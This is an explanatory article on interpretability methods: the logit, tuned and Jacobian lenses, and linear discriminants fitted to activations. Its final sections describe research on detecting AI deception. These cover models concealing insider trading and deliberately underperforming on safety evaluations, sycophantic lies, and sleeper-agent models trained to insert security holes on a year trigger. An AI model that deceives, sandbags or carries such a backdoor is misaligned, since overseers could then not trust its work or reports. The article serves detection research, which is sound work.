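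Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic saw this happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared lenses in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They numbered the layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. On a prompt that required the model to get from "Mars" to "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. Some of the intermediate words they were looking for appeared in the tuned lens's rankings, but final answers filled the top places.

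In the first third of the layers, the matrix A was effectively the identity, and when Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the tuned lens gave almost the same readings as the logit lens. Its advantage in those layers therefore came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every text. This might explain why Gupta and colleagues found that common tokens ranked highest in the early layers under the tuned lens but not under the logit lens, since a constant trained to improve predictions across all texts would favour common tokens. This is only a guess, because Gupta and colleagues used different models.

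Reading ahead does no harm in a task such as detecting prompt injections from the way a prediction develops across layers, but it is a serious problem for anyone trying to find the steps between a question and its answer.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which also uses one matrix per layer but computes it from the model's derivatives instead of training it to match the output.

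Let h be the activation at some layer and position t, and let z be the final-layer activation at position t′, which is either t or a later position. If a researcher adds a small vector δ to h, the remaining layers carry the change forward, and z changes by approximately

(∂z/∂h) δ

The matrix ∂z/∂h is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith number in z changes as the jth number in h changes.

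The Jacobian is different for every text. The same activation for "France" might make "Paris" more likely in one prompt and "wine" more likely in another. Gurnee and colleagues wanted the effects that hold across many contexts, so they took an average:

J = the average of ∂z/∂h over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

They averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, sampled from text similar to a model's training data. The readout is then

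softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The top tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they need it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", though "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word.

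Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. When t′ equals t, the residual connections carry h to the final layer unchanged, which contributes an identity matrix to the Jacobian. The rest of the Jacobian, which the logit lens ignores, describes how the later layers' additions change when h changes.

The three-token example shows how the lenses differ. In the first case, the model stores the activation as (−1, 2) and later rotates it back to (2, 1). In the second, it stores (2, 1) and later adds (−1, 2) to it.

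| Lens | Vector that enters the output step | Rotation | Constant addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | 91% "billion" | 73% "million" |
| Tuned lens | A h + b | 73% "million" | 88% "billion" |
| Jacobian lens | J h | 73% "million" | 73% "million" |

The derivative of a rotation is the rotation itself, so J undoes the change of coordinates. A constant has a derivative of zero, so it does not affect J. The Jacobian lens therefore recovers "million" in both cases.

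These cases favour the Jacobian lens because the later layers do the same thing for every text. If they rotated activations by 90 degrees clockwise for half of all texts and anticlockwise for the other half, the two Jacobians would cancel out and J would be zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that could help. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices using a weight for each.

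Computing J takes more computation than using the logit lens, but it is needed only once per model. It takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives) for each coordinate of the final activation. The largest GPT-2 would therefore need 1,600 passes per prompt, although software can run many at once. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect on the second-to-last layer instead of the last, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

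The lens also gives each token its own direction at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that, in models whose final normalisation only rescales the vector, a token's logit is the dot product of h with this fixed direction, divided by a positive number shared by all tokens. Researchers can also use these directions as bias vectors by adding them to an activation or removing them from it.

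### The three lenses on Claude

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The six kinds of prompt included two-step factual questions, arithmetic, rhyming poetry and text with typos. For each prompt, they chose one token position and checked whether the intermediate word was among each lens's top k tokens at any layer, for several values of k.

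The Jacobian lens did best on all six kinds. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

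On the Mars prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful in practice, and say it captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens in the layers where it works.

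Removing or swapping a lens's directions tests whether the model uses them, which gives stronger evidence than the rankings alone. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses. In models of three sizes, swapping one intermediate concept for another also produced the answer that fits the new concept more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with the other lenses' directions.

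The results reversed when the lenses were tested on matching the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training. The Jacobian lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, since they didn't design the lens to predict the next token. That is reasonable, but it makes the Jacobian lens unsuitable for measuring when a model's prediction settles.

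Much of the improvement comes from the choice of target positions. According to the review, versions of the lens restricted to a single position were only mildly better than the logit lens, so the rest of the gain comes from including later tokens. The review also notes that the test may understate the lens's advantage in earlier layers, because a concept counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, and the logit lens therefore gets full credit even when it finds the concept only in a late layer.

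### Why a derivative instead of a regression?

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the remaining layers with something close to a single matrix, but only the tuned lens picks up ideas that the model hasn't worked out yet. The review explains this difference by comparing the Jacobian with a linear regression. A regression finds what the final layer usually contains when an earlier layer contains "basketball", including related ideas that the model works out in between. A derivative measures the effect of a tiny increase in "basketball", which is too small to set off that further processing.

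The mathematics is less clear-cut. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a result called Stein's lemma to show that the two can be identical. If f is the function that takes h to the average of the present and later final activations, and h has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

average Jacobian of f = Cov(f(h), h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix that least-squares regression would find. If the activations were Gaussian, the average derivative would therefore be just as prone to reading ahead as a regression.

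The function f(h) = h³, whose derivative is 3h², shows why the distribution matters. If h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If h is always close to −1 or 1, the average derivative is still about 3 but the regression slope is about 1. The regression slope is lower because the regression fits a straight line joining the two clusters, and the curve is steeper than that line inside each cluster.

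The two methods can also differ because attention brings in activations from other positions, while this theorem treats the final activation as a function of h alone. If two positions tend to hold related concepts, a regression on one will pick up some of the other's effect. The Jacobian avoids this by changing only one activation and holding the other position's earlier activations fixed. The tuned lens also differs from an ordinary regression in its training objective and in predicting only the current position's next token.

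Applying J to a whole activation h is a further approximation. A Jacobian describes small changes accurately, but h isn't small. Yan and colleagues separate the resulting error into a part from the curvature of the later layers, which no linear map can reproduce, and a part from activations that aren't Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, an open model, both parts were smaller in layers closer to the output.

They also found that a small fraction of position pairs accounted for most of J. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to one close by, and others involved a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. Averaging over the remaining pairs seems to add mainly noise. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 10–20% of positions with the largest derivatives, the lens recovered intermediate concepts significantly better.

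### Noisy layers and missing words

The Jacobian lens doesn't make the earliest layers readable. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's readings were mostly noise, and the three lenses almost never agreed on the top token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain little content that the model could put into words, or whether they contain such content but J can't translate it. The large errors that Yan and colleagues measured in early layers make the second explanation more plausible, but they don't show that such content exists.

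The lens is also limited to concepts that have their own token. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. Similarly, many models split numbers into digits, according to the review, so a model may have a single direction for twenty-two but no token that matches it. Gurnee and colleagues propose ways to build directions for longer phrases, though they expect that others can improve on these methods.

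Even a good list leaves out how the concepts relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank highly, the list doesn't show that the model has connected the number to the legs. Some lists also made no sense to Gurnee and colleagues, who haven't measured how often this happens.

### A failed test on GPT-2

The self-described beginner whose GPT-2 rankings appeared in the previous section was mainly testing the Jacobian lens. In September 2026, they reported that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers measured in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two nearly tied, with ranks of 220 and 221. In the smallest model's early layers, the Jacobian lens's median rank for the model's final answer was in the thousands, while the logit lens's was 43 or better.

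A programming error is possible but seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. Setting J to the identity gave exactly the logit lens's output, and the derivatives matched direct measurements of the effects of small changes to the activations.

The main test measured how well each lens recovered the model's own next-token prediction. The GPT-2 result agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' earlier finding that the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at this on Claude. The test doesn't address their main claim about the lens, because none of the prompts had a known intermediate concept to recover.

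A second test, which is harder to dismiss, used layer 9 of the smallest GPT-2 to predict each of five later tokens in the text. This should suit the Jacobian lens, which is built partly from effects on later positions, but it still did worse, giving those tokens thousands of times less probability on average (geometric mean). In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew overall as the tokens got further away. However, a lens that correctly showed an unspoken concept would also score badly on this test, since the concept might never appear in the text.

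The small amount of fitting data may also partly explain the result. The author began with 30 sequences and later tried 150, compared with Anthropic's 1,000. But on Sonnet 4.5, ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediates, and going from 30 to 150 made little difference on GPT-2.

The choice of token positions made a much bigger difference. Leaving out the first 16 tokens of each sequence when computing J improved the average median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out the first 32 improved it to 408. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful benefit from excluding the first few tokens on Sonnet 4.5, so settings that work on Claude may need adjusting for GPT-2. Even with the best of these settings, the Jacobian lens still performed worse at every layer. Both GPT-2 models are also very small (124 million and 355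 million parameters) and may do little of the multi-step processing that the lens is good at revealing.

### Common tokens and rank scores

The most useful finding from the GPT-2 test applies to every lens. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens both use GPT-2's output step, which favours common tokens by fixed amounts, and this improves both lenses' ranks. These amounts had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Subtracting them moved the Jacobian lens's median rank at the earliest layer from 2,759 to 40,992 out of 50,257, which is worse than random guessing. The original ranks were therefore very misleading, although the logit lens still did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers.

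A later experiment showed even more clearly that one lens can beat another in a rank-based comparison while giving nearly the same list for every text. The author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J and set the rest to zero. The resulting Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Most of the remaining entries came from two coordinates that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2.

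Researchers can detect this by reading the top tokens, counting how many different ones appear, and comparing the lens with a fixed list of common tokens. Gurnee and colleagues' test is less affected by the problem because its answers are words like "Mars" instead of whatever token comes next.

### Results on other open models

Replications on newer open models have been more favourable. A reviewer who had access to the paper before writing the review reproduced its core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer was convinced that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens, but expects it to miss some concepts and return many false positives.

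*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top concept from layers 22 to 24, after which the top concepts shifted towards body parts. This result favours the Jacobian lens, but it comes from a single prompt.

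The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* used Anthropic's six sets of prompts to test a Jacobian lens fitted to 23 layers, the same number as in the GPT-2 medium test. It scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets. On the prompts with typos, it scored 0.78 against the logit lens's 0.43, where 1 means the intermediate always ranks first. A tutorial is weak evidence on its own, but the result suggests the choice of test explains much of the disagreement with the GPT-2 medium result.

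The difference between the lenses can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for cases where the correct answer ranked in the top ten at an intermediate layer but the model didn't give it. The Jacobian lens found 25 cases and the logit lens found 21. In the other four, the answer ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. With a cut-off at rank 25, both lenses would have found those four cases.

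Lenses take more care to fit on unusual designs such as looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) first treated each looped model as a single long network and measured effects on its last state. The resulting lenses were useless as readouts on both models. Changing only the target, to a state that the earlier activations could influence, fixed the problem.

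Other researchers can now run these comparisons without computing J themselves. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* page offers fitted lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Its developers found that concept swaps easily became too strong in smaller models, and that they had to swap concepts at fewer layers to get the intended answer.

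## How a linear discriminant is computed from activations

A linear discriminant needs labelled examples of a concept but, unlike the lenses, doesn't need a token for it. A researcher collects texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, stores the model's activations on both, and fits a direction and a threshold that separate the two sets of activations. Ronald Fisher published linear discriminant analysis (LDA), the statistical method behind this, in 1936, and used it to distinguish species of iris by their flower measurements.

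### Collecting the activations

The two sets of texts should differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They chose countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than the rest, and a discriminant could have scored well by detecting the word "China".

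Examples of behaviours in conversation take more work to collect. For sycophancy, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, first asked Llama-3.3-70B multiple-choice science questions with no context. They then repeated each question with a biography of an invented expert who stated an answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie, and paired it with an honest case in which the question and biography were the same but the expert agreed with the model's original answer. The model was sycophantic only 8.5% of the time, so this procedure needs many questions to produce a few examples.

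A model can also perform some behaviours on request. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) uses pairs of prompts, one that requires the behaviour and a reference prompt that doesn't.

The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice by swapping activations between prompts. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Swaps had a large effect at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the position where the model gives its answer. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of the statement, at layer 15. Activations at the word before the full stop sometimes clustered by that word,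 whether or not the statement was true.

High accuracy on the training data isn't enough to justify choosing a layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes for simple facts were almost perfect from layer 4. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on statements containing "not", which means they rated true statements as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

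Marks and Tegmark saw a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-13B and suggest that early layers represent something like "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China".

The last step before fitting is to set some data aside for testing. Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and tested it on the other 20%. This is a fairly easy test because both parts share a template and a topic. A researcher who tries many layers should choose between them using a third set of texts, because the best of many test scores is partly due to luck.

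### Three ways to find a direction

Let μ₁ be the average activation for texts with the behaviour and μ₀ the average for texts without it. The simplest discriminant uses the difference of means:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Its threshold usually goes halfway between the two averages, which makes b = −w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe.

LDA also uses the within-class covariance matrix Σ. To compute it, we subtract from each activation the average of its own class, then measure how the remainders vary together. The direction is

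w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

This formula follows from an assumption that the activations in each class have a Gaussian distribution, with different averages but the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities at an activation h is then

½(h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₀) − ½(h − μ₁)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ₁)

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. When we multiply this out, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears once with each sign and cancels. What remains is w·h − w·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2, which is a linear discriminant with its threshold halfway between the averages.

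If the behaviour occurs in a fraction π of cases, LDA adds log(π/(1 − π)) to b. For a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, this lowers every score by 4.6. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other rule, linear or non-linear, makes fewer errors on average. If the covariances differ, the squared terms don't cancel and the best boundary is curved.

Logistic regression does not make LDA's assumption about Gaussian distributions. It models the probability of the behaviour as 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·h + b, and chooses the w and b that make the training labels most probable. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes this w as perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. Marks and Tegmark show that logistic regression and LDA give the same direction when that assumption holds and the data are unlimited.

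Zou and colleagues use a variant that needs few or no labels. They take the differences between the activations of paired texts and find the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, a 2024 blog post, describes a version that pairs texts at random and uses labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true". The variant depends on the behaviour being the largest source of variation between the texts. If the texts differ more in length or topic, the direction will probably reflect that instead.

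### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. Honest answers average (−1, 0) and lies average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). The covariance matrix is

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Each number therefore has a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8. Both classes are Gaussian, and there are as many lies as honest answers.

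The difference of means points along (1, 0), so the second number doesn't affect the classification. The averages are 2 standard deviations apart, and the threshold is 1 standard deviation from each, so the discriminant classifies 84% of answers correctly.

For LDA, the inverse of Σ is [[2.78, −2.22], [−2.22, 2.78]]. Multiplying this by (2, 0) gives w = (5.56, −4.44), which is (0.78, −0.62) when scaled to length 1. The averages are closer together along this direction, 1.56 apart, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.47, so the classes are 3.33 standard deviations apart and accuracy rises to 95%.

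The second number helps even though its average is the same for lies and honest answers, because it tends to rise with the first. For example, an honest answer with the activation (0.5, 1.8) has a positive first number, so the difference of means classifies it as a lie. But its second number is unusually high, so the first is probably high for reasons unrelated to lying. LDA gives this answer a score of −5.2, which corresponds to odds of about 185 to 1 that it is honest.

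Another way to understand LDA is through whitening, a transformation that removes the covariances from a set of activations (Feucht, 2026, *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*). One version multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.

In the example, the activations vary most along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 1.8, and least along (1, −1), with a variance of 0.2. Whitening compresses the first direction and stretches the second. The mean difference then has a length of 3.33, which equals the separation that LDA achieved. Marks and Tegmark point out that LDA amounts to whitening the activations and then using the difference of means.

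### Telling classes apart and describing how they differ

LDA separates the classes better in this example, but its direction is 39 degrees away from the direction in which they differ. In Marks and Tegmark's geometric explanation, a model represents truth along one direction, θₜ, and an unrelated feature along another, θ_f, which isn't at right angles to θₜ. The statements vary in both truth and the unrelated feature.

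The two-dimensional example fits this description if θₜ is (1, 0) and θ_f is the diagonal (1, 1). The unrelated feature adds noise to the score unless the scoring direction is perpendicular to θ_f, as (0.71, −0.71) is. LDA's direction, (0.78, −0.62), differs slightly from this because the activations also vary in other ways. Logistic regression makes the same kind of adjustment.

The difference of means gives θₜ because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels. If a researcher later edits a model's activations, adding the direction (0.78, −0.62) also changes their second number, even though lies and honest answers have the same average there.

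Shuffling the data shows that correlations cause the discrepancy. If we shuffle the second numbers among the lies, and separately among the honest answers, the averages stay the same but the correlations disappear. Given enough examples, logistic regression on the shuffled data would find the direction (1, 0).

However, the difference of means recovers θₜ only if the other feature is unrelated to truth. If that feature is higher by an amount c in the true statements, the difference of means becomes θₜ + cθ_f. This is why the choice of false countries mattered, and why Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on statements together with their negations. "Close association" is correlated with truth in the original statements and with falsehood in the negated ones, so its contributions tend to cancel.

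### Transfer between datasets

A stricter test is to fit a direction on one dataset and use it on another. Marks and Tegmark compared the difference of means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, which uses pairs of opposite statements but no labels. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference of means did worse than the other two. In the 13B and 70B models, all three transferred about equally well.

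The choice of method seems to have mattered less than the model and the data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their equivalents with "smaller". In the two larger models, these probes were over 95% accurate on Spanish translations, regardless of method. Training on opposite statements improved average accuracy on the other datasets.

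Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes simply detected likely text. They trained separate probes on non-factual passages that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely token. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, which suggests that the truth probes had detected something other than likelihood.

They used LDA only when the training and test data came from the same dataset, so their comparison doesn't show how well it transfers. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tests this with about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, covering eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. It compares each probe's accuracy on a new dataset with the accuracy of probes trained directly on that dataset. The best probe used the difference of means and recovered 92.8% of that accuracy on average.

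LDA did so badly that the blogger wondered whether the code had a bug, although it came from a standard library. A researcher who worked on *The Geometry of Truth* replied that they had found the same thing, with LDA improving accuracy on the training dataset but transferring less well than the difference of means.

The two-dimensional example suggests why. Suppose a new dataset has the same averages but a correlation of −0.8 instead of 0.8. The difference of means is still 84% accurate, but LDA's accuracy drops from 95% to 72% because it corrects for the original correlation.

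More recent evidence favours logistic regression. Ying and colleagues compared it with LDA and the difference of means on Llama-3.3-70B and chose it for its performance across five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But they had already used logistic regression to select the five layers in the comparison, which may have given it an advantage. It is therefore unclear whether logistic regression or the difference of means is better, but LDA looks like the riskiest choice for new kinds of data.

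Researchers also disagree about whether a general truth direction exists. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one reason why it might. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and, much later, learned to separate true statements from false ones linearly, which helped it predict later tokens.

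*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise well, but *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, from Apple, reports that classifiers for different tasks have little in common and fail to transfer.

Ying and colleagues found both patterns in the same model. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but performed close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies and on statements that followed a request to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the model did have a general direction, but training on one kind of data didn't find it.

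They also argue that researchers have compared directions in a misleading way. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which was near zero for most pairs of probes, even pairs that transferred almost perfectly. The activations had 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all their variation lay in 100 to 200 directions at most. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining directions without this affecting their scores. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of all the test activations:

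(w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

This formula accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is partly expected, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and is almost perfect, another probe with closely matching scores must also do well. Even so, the finding means that a low cosine similarity is weak evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately.

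### Thousands of coordinates, hundreds of examples

LDA requires an estimate of the whole covariance matrix. For the largest GPT-2, whose activations have 1,600 coordinates, the matrix has about 1.3 million distinct entries. If a researcher has 128 texts in each of two classes, the activations vary around their class averages in at most 254 independent directions, and the estimated variance in the other 1,346 is zero. The matrix is therefore singular, meaning it has no inverse, and the LDA formula can't be applied as it stands.

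More data helps only slowly. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) fitted all three kinds of direction to 500 positive and 500 negative activations for each of 36 behaviours. The activations came from Llama-2-7B-Chat and had 4,096 coordinates each, so 1,000 examples were too few to make the covariance matrix invertible.

Overfitting is a related problem. With more coordinates than examples, some direction will almost always separate the training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that a behaviour has a direction. Logistic regression also never reaches a final answer on perfectly separable data, because it can always make the labels more probable by making w longer. A penalty on the length of w prevents this. Ying and colleagues tried six penalty strengths ranging from a millionth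 to 10,000.

The usual remedy for LDA is shrinkage. Instead of inverting Σ, the researcher inverts

Σ + γI

where I is the identity matrix and γ is a positive number. This adds γ to the variance in every direction, so none is zero. A small γ gives something close to ordinary LDA, and a very large one gives the difference of means. The table shows the effect in the two-dimensional example.

| Matrix inverted | Direction | Distance between averages | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Accuracy if the correlation reverses |
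|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Σ (LDA) | (0.78, −0.62) | 1.56 | 0.47 | 95% | 72% |
| Σ + I | (0.93, −0.37) | 1.86 | 0.67 | 92% | 77% |
| Σ + γI, with γ very large (difference of means) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 84% | 84% |

Shrinkage reduces accuracy on the original data here because the example uses the exact covariance. With a poor estimate, it can improve accuracy by preventing directions with tiny estimated variances from dominating w. A researcher can choose γ by trying several values on texts outside both the training and test sets. A strong penalty in logistic regression also pulls w towards the difference of means when the classes are balanced.

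The difference of means doesn't require the covariance matrix, but it still has sampling error. Suppose the true difference has length 2 and all 1,600 coordinates have variance 1. With 128 texts per class, the error has a typical length of 5, and the estimated direction is about 68 degrees off. If the variation is instead confined to 100 directions, each with variance 1, the error has length 1.25 and the angle is about 32 degrees. Real activations are probably closer to the second case, given what Ying and colleagues found, which may be why a few hundred examples are often enough.

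*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) compared the difference of means with the LDA direction by adding each to activations, using 128 texts per class. The difference of means generally changed the models' behaviour more. Pham and colleagues suggest that LDA needed many more examples to estimate the covariance. This is plausible, but LDA might have done worse even with a perfect estimate, because it finds the direction that best separates the classes rather than the one in which their means differ. They also used only one value of γ, 0.0001, and stronger shrinkage might have narrowed the gap.

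### Differences that averages miss

Pham and colleagues mainly object to the difference of means itself, because two classes can have the same average and still be different. Suppose an activation is a single number that averages 0 for both honest answers and lies, but has a standard deviation of 1 for honest answers and 3 for lies. The difference of means is zero, but a rule that labels an answer a lie whenever the number is more than 1.57 away from zero would be right 74% of the time.

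LDA can't separate two classes that have the same mean activation, because multiplying a mean difference of zero by Σ⁻¹ still gives zero. Logistic regression and other linear discriminants have the same limitation. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that the best linear predictor gives every activation the same score when the class means are equal.

Pham and colleagues transform the activations before computing the difference of means. They multiply each activation by a fixed random matrix to produce a longer vector, such as one with 8,192 numbers, and then shrink the negative numbers by a constant factor. This makes the averages depend partly on the size of the original numbers, regardless of sign. For example, if the original numbers have the same mean for honest answers and lies, but their average size is 0.8 for honest answers and 2.4 for lies, the difference of means is no longer zero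 after the transformation.

Their experiments show mostly modest improvements in steering. The theory assumes that a model's features are Gaussian and independent, and it guarantees a benefit only when the classes' variances differ enough compared with their averages. The method is also less simple. It adds a constant vector in the larger space and then converts the result back to the model's own coordinates, so the change to the original activation depends on that activation and is no longer a bias vector.

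## How well discriminant scores detect behaviour

A discriminant can serve as a detector that flags an example when its score passes a threshold. Such detectors often separate test examples almost perfectly. However, a detector meant to identify lying may have picked up only something that accompanied lying in the test, depending on how the researcher chose the examples.

### Deception probes on Llama

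Much of the later work builds on Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which fitted logistic regression to activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. One of its two training sets came from Zou and colleagues and used contrasting instructions. The other contained roleplaying scenarios in which the model's character had an incentive to lie.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction method. The researchers prompt the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases, they supply the same factual statement as the model's reply and leave out the activations from the statement's last five tokens. The remaining text might be "The blue whale is the", which is not yet true or false, so the probe has to detect which instruction the model received.

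Apollo Research tested the probes on replies that Llama wrote itself in more realistic settings, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probes detected 95–99% of deceptive responses.

GPT-4o did about as well as the probes by reading the transcripts, even though Apollo Research had put more work into refining the probes. The study therefore doesn't show that probes can find deception that a careful reader would miss.

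The probe also wrongly flagged honest confessions of earlier deception. On some responses, the scores for individual tokens looked reasonable but their average led to the wrong classification. One false alarm, on a plainly honest response, had no obvious explanation. The probe fired far less on ordinary chat, so Apollo Research suspected that it partly detected text related to deception.

The recall figures may also be too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce them only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe averages its token scores over each response, so the threshold should be the value exceeded by 1% of those averages on ordinary chat. The code instead pooled the tokens from all responses and used the value exceeded by 1% of tokens. Correcting the threshold lowered recall to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher,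 which means the original flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic reported similarly good results with much less training data. It tested "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024.

The simplest detector used two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "no" and the other "yes". Anthropic subtracted the "yes" text's final activation from the "no" text's, which is the difference of means with one example per class. It then used the difference to score the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written any code. The AUROC was 0.993, and similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method worked across several base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

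Anthropic ran checks to see whether such a simple method really worked. It found no separation in Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, as it should. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and training on questions that merely had an obvious factual answer gave up to 0.987. The content of the training question therefore mattered less than it first appeared.

In the middle layers, the largest source of variation in activations across coding prompts was whether the prompt contained the trigger. Almost any direction with a component along that axis would therefore separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. The same axis barely separated non-coding prompts with different years, so it seemed to represent whether the model would misbehave and not just the date.

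Anthropic warned that its own training might have made this feature unusually prominent. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no such feature.

### Is inserted behaviour easier to detect?

Later work supports this warning but doesn't confirm it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether a sleeper agent is deceiving anyone strategically, since it may just have a conditioned reflex, like an opossum playing dead. A detector that picks up the reflex might miss a plan to mislead someone. *Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training on a two-way trigger, such as whether the year is 2023 or 2024, creates a clean linear boundary that gradual training would be unlikely to produce. This is a plausible argument rather than an experimental result.

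Apollo Research also tried an Anthropic-style probe fitted to a single question. It worked poorly on Apollo's deception tests, which involved no inserted trigger.

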